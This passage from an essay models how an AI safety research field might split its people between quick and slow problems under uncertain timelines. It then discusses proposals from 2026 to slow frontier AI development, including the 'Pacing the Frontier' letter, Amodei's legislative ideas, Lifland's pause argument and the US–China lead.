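On the square-root curve, the first person to work on a slow problem contributes the most. This is often unrealistic, because a lone theorist with nobody to check the arguments may achieve almost nothing. Kitcher considered a second curve, on which returns rise slowly at first, speed up once a method has enough people, and then level off.

Suppose slow work is worthless below some minimum share of the field, and above it the value grows with the square root of the share. With q at 0.1, the best share for slow work is 20%. If the minimum is 30%, the field should put 30% on slow work, and it loses very little by doing so. Meeting the minimum is worthwhile until it reaches 64%, where the field does just as well with nobody on slow work. So a team of three whose slow project needs two people should drop it, because two is 67% of the team. Several such teams could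 pool people for a slow project, and each could keep most of its staff on quick work.

Kitcher identified a related problem. When a method needs many people to get started, nobody gains by joining it alone, so self-interested scientists in a large community may all stay with their current methods. His solution is for a laboratory director to change subject and bring the students along. A funder could achieve the same result by hiring a whole group at once.

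The best share of slow work is lower if people become less productive when they switch to it. If they are only half as productive as the example assumes, the best share at q = 0.2 drops from 50% to 20%. A field can avoid some of this loss by assigning newcomers to slow work and leaving experienced people where they are. But newcomers make mistakes that experienced people would not, and slow work gives them little feedback.

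AI systems that do research would change the calculation more than anything else. Suppose the chance that time runs out is the same every year. If q is 0.1 for slow work that takes six years, it is about 0.32 for work that takes three. An AI system that halved the time needed for slow work would therefore raise slow work's best share of researchers from 20% to 71%. If the system also doubled the value of quick work, that share would be 38%.

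AI could just as easily lower the best share for slow work. Anthropic's automated researchers did well on failures that a program could score, which are mostly quick problems. If AI doubles the value of quick work and does nothing for slow work, the best share for slow work at q = 0.1 falls to about 6%. The AI systems able to do slow research may also be the ones whose arrival sets the deadline.

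Quick and slow work can affect each other, though the example treats them as independent. Quick work that makes the next generation of AI systems trustworthy could let those systems take over the slow problems, as Hobbhahn hopes. Slow work might show that people doing quick work are measuring the wrong thing. Either possibility is a reason to keep some people on each.

Forecasters disagree about q, but in the example, getting it wrong does less harm than one might expect. If the field plans for q = 0.1 when the true value is 0.4, it puts 20% of its people on slow work instead of 80%, and its expected total is 0.179 instead of 0.224, a loss of a fifth. Planning for 0.4 when the true value is 0.1 also loses a fifth. An even split loses only about 5% in either case. People who can't agree about timelines might therefore agree on something near half and half, and argue instead about how valuable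 the slow work would be if it had time to succeed. They could also average their estimates of q, since the expected total is linear in q. If 0.1 and 0.4 seem equally likely, the field should plan for 0.25, which puts 61% of its people on slow work.

### Slowing AI development to gain time

People can also try to change q. In July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and legal means of slowing automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counts 1,134 of these employees. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, use "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed, within a country or worldwide.

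Time gained this way helps slow research only if somebody is doing it. In the example, raising q from 0.1 to 0.4 doubles the value of the field's work from 0.112 to 0.224 if people move to slow work until 80% are doing it. If the share stays at 20%, the value rises only to 0.179. If everybody does quick work, it stays at 0.10 however long the delay. Quick work might also benefit from extra time, but the example ignores that.

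On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published proposals for US legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), they include risk assessments before companies train advanced models, independent tests after which the government could block a model, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. He wants progress slow enough "for safety to keep up".

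Even 90-day waits add up. If new generations of models would otherwise arrive every six months, a 90-day wait for each would stretch four years of progress to about six. In practice the waits would add less time, since a company could use them to prepare other parts of the next model.

Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, or about 2% of six years. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to compliance, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Most of this work sounds quick. Smaller internal experiments continued, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

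Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become. Such a limit could give researchers working on slow problems an open-ended amount of time, if governments could measure capability well enough to enforce it and did not raise the limit whenever a company reached it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that Amodei's proposals would gain far too little time. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international agreement. In the terms of the example, Lifland thinks quick work will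 not be enough, so a small increase in q has little value.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders take the opposite view and have a bill to ban AI systems too powerful for people to control.

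The objection about China depends partly on facts. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not copy and learn from American companies. When American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to learn from and slow down too. The analysis concludes that limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. American companies might keep their whole lead if they only held back finished models for longer, but this would not slow the growth of capabilities. Lifland and his colleagues also expect domestic limits to slow Chinese companies.

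Even so, a lead of about a year is much shorter than the six years in the example or the many years Lifland wants. A slowdown that long probably needs China's agreement, which looked difficult to get in September 2026, when TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic".

A slowdown also has to be predictable. If companies and governments extended a pause six weeks at a time, researchers might end up with six years, but none would have had a good reason at the start to begin a six-year project, and few funders would have paid for one. A firm three-year commitment could produce more slow research than six years that nobody expected.
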